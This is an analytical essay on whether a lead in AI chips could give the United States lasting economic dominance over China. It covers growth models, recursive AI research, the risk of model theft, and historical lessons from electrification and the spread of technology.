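These growth rates are for an economy that already has the right industries and is fully automated. Binder expects the transition to start slowly. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, and total output would also take several years to double. If all complements followed the schedule for electricity and the rival's chips stayed fixed, the leader in the example would produce about 2.5 times as much as the rival after five years. If the rival's chips grew tenfold instead, the leader's advantage would last about ten months. So even a forecast of explosive growth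 looks much like the 25 per cent rows of the table for its first five years.

Some tasks may always need people. Binder argues that if one task in twenty does, workers freed from the other nineteen could do it until production had grown twentyfold. This assumes that they can learn it. If the task requires a rare skill, production would reach its limit much sooner. In Jones and Tonetti's slow case, essential human tasks hold American growth to 2.5 per cent a year even in 2075.

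On natural resources, he points out that mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output, so even much higher mining costs would do little to slow growth. Oil is the exception. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that replacing fossil fuels with solar or nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to around a year and a half.

Binder also considers slow adoption, but argues that a few years' delay hardly matters when nobody knows whether AI of this kind will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable if the question is whether explosive growth will happen at all, but a few years' delay does matter to a country whose chip lead may last only five years.

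Governments might also refuse to allow such growth. Binder thinks investment would move to places that allowed it, because the profits would be enormous. So far, local opposition has been fairly effective. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

The technical study also assumes a closed economy. American factories buy many of their machines abroad, a dependence criticized in the October proclamation on robotics. A country that had to make those machines itself before it could expand would start more slowly than the tables suggest.

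### Whether fast growth favours chips or factories

The fastest-growing economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion* consists mainly of heavy industry. Construction rises from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent of output, machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent, and primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent. Robot manufacturing makes up 1.4 per cent and data centres 0.5 per cent. The United States has too many services and too little heavy industry for this kind of growth. The study compares 18 rich countries and finds that their maximum growth rates are broadly similar, but it doesn't include China.

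If growth rates are similar, the outcome depends on how many factories each country starts with and when it starts. Binder calculates that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start gives a country four times its rival's production. By the same arithmetic, a rival that starts with three times as many factories cancels a head start of 1.6 years. One that starts with seven times as many, roughly China's advantage in yearly installations of factory robots, cancels a head start of 2.8 years.

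The essay on AI safety and the race with China equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. If output doubled every year, that lead would multiply production by two to four. It would have to last at least 1.6 years to offset a threefold advantage in factories, and even two years would not offset a sevenfold one. Slower industrial growth would favour the country with more factories. If output doubled every two years, the same lead would multiply production by only 1.4 to 2, which would not offset either advantage.

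This comparison assumes that the rival can't start until it has matched the leader's AI, but it might be able to start with fewer chips or weaker models. The technical study's central estimate is that a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips can replace about 130 full-time workers. On that estimate, the 879,000 H200s that Washington approved for China could have replaced about 14 million. If each worker takes a hundred times as much computing, the total falls to about 140,000. The study's plausible range for the computing power needed to match a human brain spans four orders of magnitude. At the low end, China would have enough chips to automate its factories and denying it chips would achieve little, while at the high end chips would remain its bottleneck for years.

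Growth that keeps speeding up would help the leader more. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the…* explains that countries growing at the same constant rate keep their relative sizes, but a leader can keep pulling further ahead if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger. Suppose output doubles every year at first and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, which Davidson and Hadshar consider a plausible rate of learning. A country with a one-year head start produces twice as much as its rival after three years, four times as much after four and a half, and eleven times as much after five and a quarter.

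But experience in making robots speeds up the doubling, and China currently gets more of that experience because it makes more robots. The essay also argues that a country could be sure of outgrowing everyone else only if it began with more than half of world output, because it could then refuse to trade with the rest and still pull away. Trade and the spread of technology would work against the leader, so it would have to try hard to keep its advantage.

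A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* disagrees. The commenter argues that once AI does all the sensitive research, no human employees will be left to leak secrets, and that even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow the world. The commenter makes an exception for a physical attack or a very strong trade embargo. The embargo is a big exception, because a small country would have to import most of its metals and machinery.

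### Whether AI research can make a lead permanent

A chip lead might also last because AI improves AI. In January 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a surprisingly capable model, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended export controls in an essay that 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* quotes at length. Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that if China couldn't get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. He wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help build better AI.

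Amodei presented this as a possibility, but his company, Anthropic, has since made the claim more firmly. *2028* (2026) argues that more compute lets researchers run more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and that better models then do more of the research. It says the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act now. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict, which is a reason to look for independent evidence.

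Cunningham and colleagues provide some. They ask when progress in AI would keep accelerating even if researchers got no extra staff or chips. In their model this happens if:

return to research × effect of better AI on research × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. Algorithms and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the first term is about one. They estimate the last term at 6.5. For the product of the three terms to exceed one, the middle term, which is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the index, must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

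The best available estimate is that productivity rises by about 9 per cent, compounded, for each point that models gain. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and the company's engineers reported in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overstated the gain, so the true figure for the period is likely lower. But they expect the figure to be rising, and they don't rule out that it will pass the threshold soon.

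The difference between 9 and 15 per cent affects how long a lead lasts. At 9 per cent, the three terms multiply to a little under 0.6. Extra research inputs would then eventually improve algorithms a little over twice as much as they would without AI's help, before the improvement levelled off. A country with more chips would get a larger lead from them, but would gradually lose it if its rival obtained as many. Above the threshold, the lead could keep widening by itself.

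A shortage of compute could slow AI progress while helping the chip leader stay ahead. Cunningham and colleagues list it among the best reasons to doubt that AI progress will accelerate, since new algorithms need testing on chips. They cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research compute in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments. If research needs that many chips, a country without them can't keep up. If AI could instead make rapid progress with few experiments, the leader might pull away first, but China would also need fewer chips to follow.

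Theft could also shorten the lead. A commenter in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls* objects that China and others could steal the first superhuman models almost immediately, but adds that they probably wouldn't have enough chips to run them on a competitive scale. A thief would avoid the cost of training a model but would need chips to run copies of it as AI workers, so chip controls would still limit how much the thief could use it.

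Even a lasting lead in AI research might not spread to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate in narrow, easily checked tasks, such as mathematics and improving algorithms, than across all paid work. Anthropic concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster across its economy and security services.

Some uses of AI need no robots or laboratories. According to Anthropic, its Mythos Preview model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An intelligence agency could use the same ability to break into foreign networks, so a lead of a few months could matter before either country had built any more factories. That fits Amodei's stated aim of preventing Chinese military dominance, not keeping China from the benefits of AI in science and medicine. There is much less reason to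 expect a short lead to bring lasting economic dominance.

### Electric motors and the spread of technology

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) asks whether AI will repeat what happened in the Industrial Revolution, when the first countries to industrialise pulled far ahead of the rest. History gives some reason to think being first with a technology matters less than using it widely.

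In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how slowly American factories adopted electric power. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American manufacturing. The large productivity gains came in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations.

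This was partly because factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept everything else, including the overhead shafts and belts that drove the machines. The larger savings came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. But few wanted to scrap a factory that still had years of use left.

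The scarce complement in this case was a factory designed for electricity, and buying more motors didn't provide one. If AI also requires companies to rearrange their work, counting robots will overstate how fast the complement is growing. A five-year chip lead would be very short compared with the time electrification took. David's account also suggests that China may have an advantage, because a country that builds many new factories can design them around AI, while older factories elsewhere must be renovated first.

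Binder expects AI to spread faster than that. He compares AI workers to newly arrived skilled employees, who can fit into an existing company, and notes that people took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. But people can use a tool without reorganising their work around it. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

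The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied both industrial revolutions and the contest between the United States and Japan in information technology. In an interview published by the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025), he says that in all three cases the countries that gained most had spread a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, which required large numbers of ordinary engineers who could adapt it. The usual theory instead holds that a country rises by monopolising innovation in a fast-growing new industry. In the second industrial revolution, for example, Germany was ahead in chemicals, but the United States spread machine-based manufacturing more widely and became the leading economic power.

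Ding's theory doesn't necessarily favour the country with more factories. He told the think tank EIG (2024) that Japanese consumer electronics dominated world markets in the 1980s while Japan's service industries lagged behind. He sees a risk that China's services will likewise lag behind its very successful electric cars. China's government is trying to avoid that. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* describes a strategy of fitting AI to specific industries, in the belief that this will bring benefits sooner than building the most advanced models. Japan's experience suggests that if the strategy works only in manufacturing, the gains to the whole economy will be disappointing.

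Three cases are a small sample, and they all involve technologies that people had to learn to use. An AI that could learn a company's work by itself would need far fewer engineers to adapt it. It could then spread much faster than electric motors did, until a country ran out of chips to run it on.
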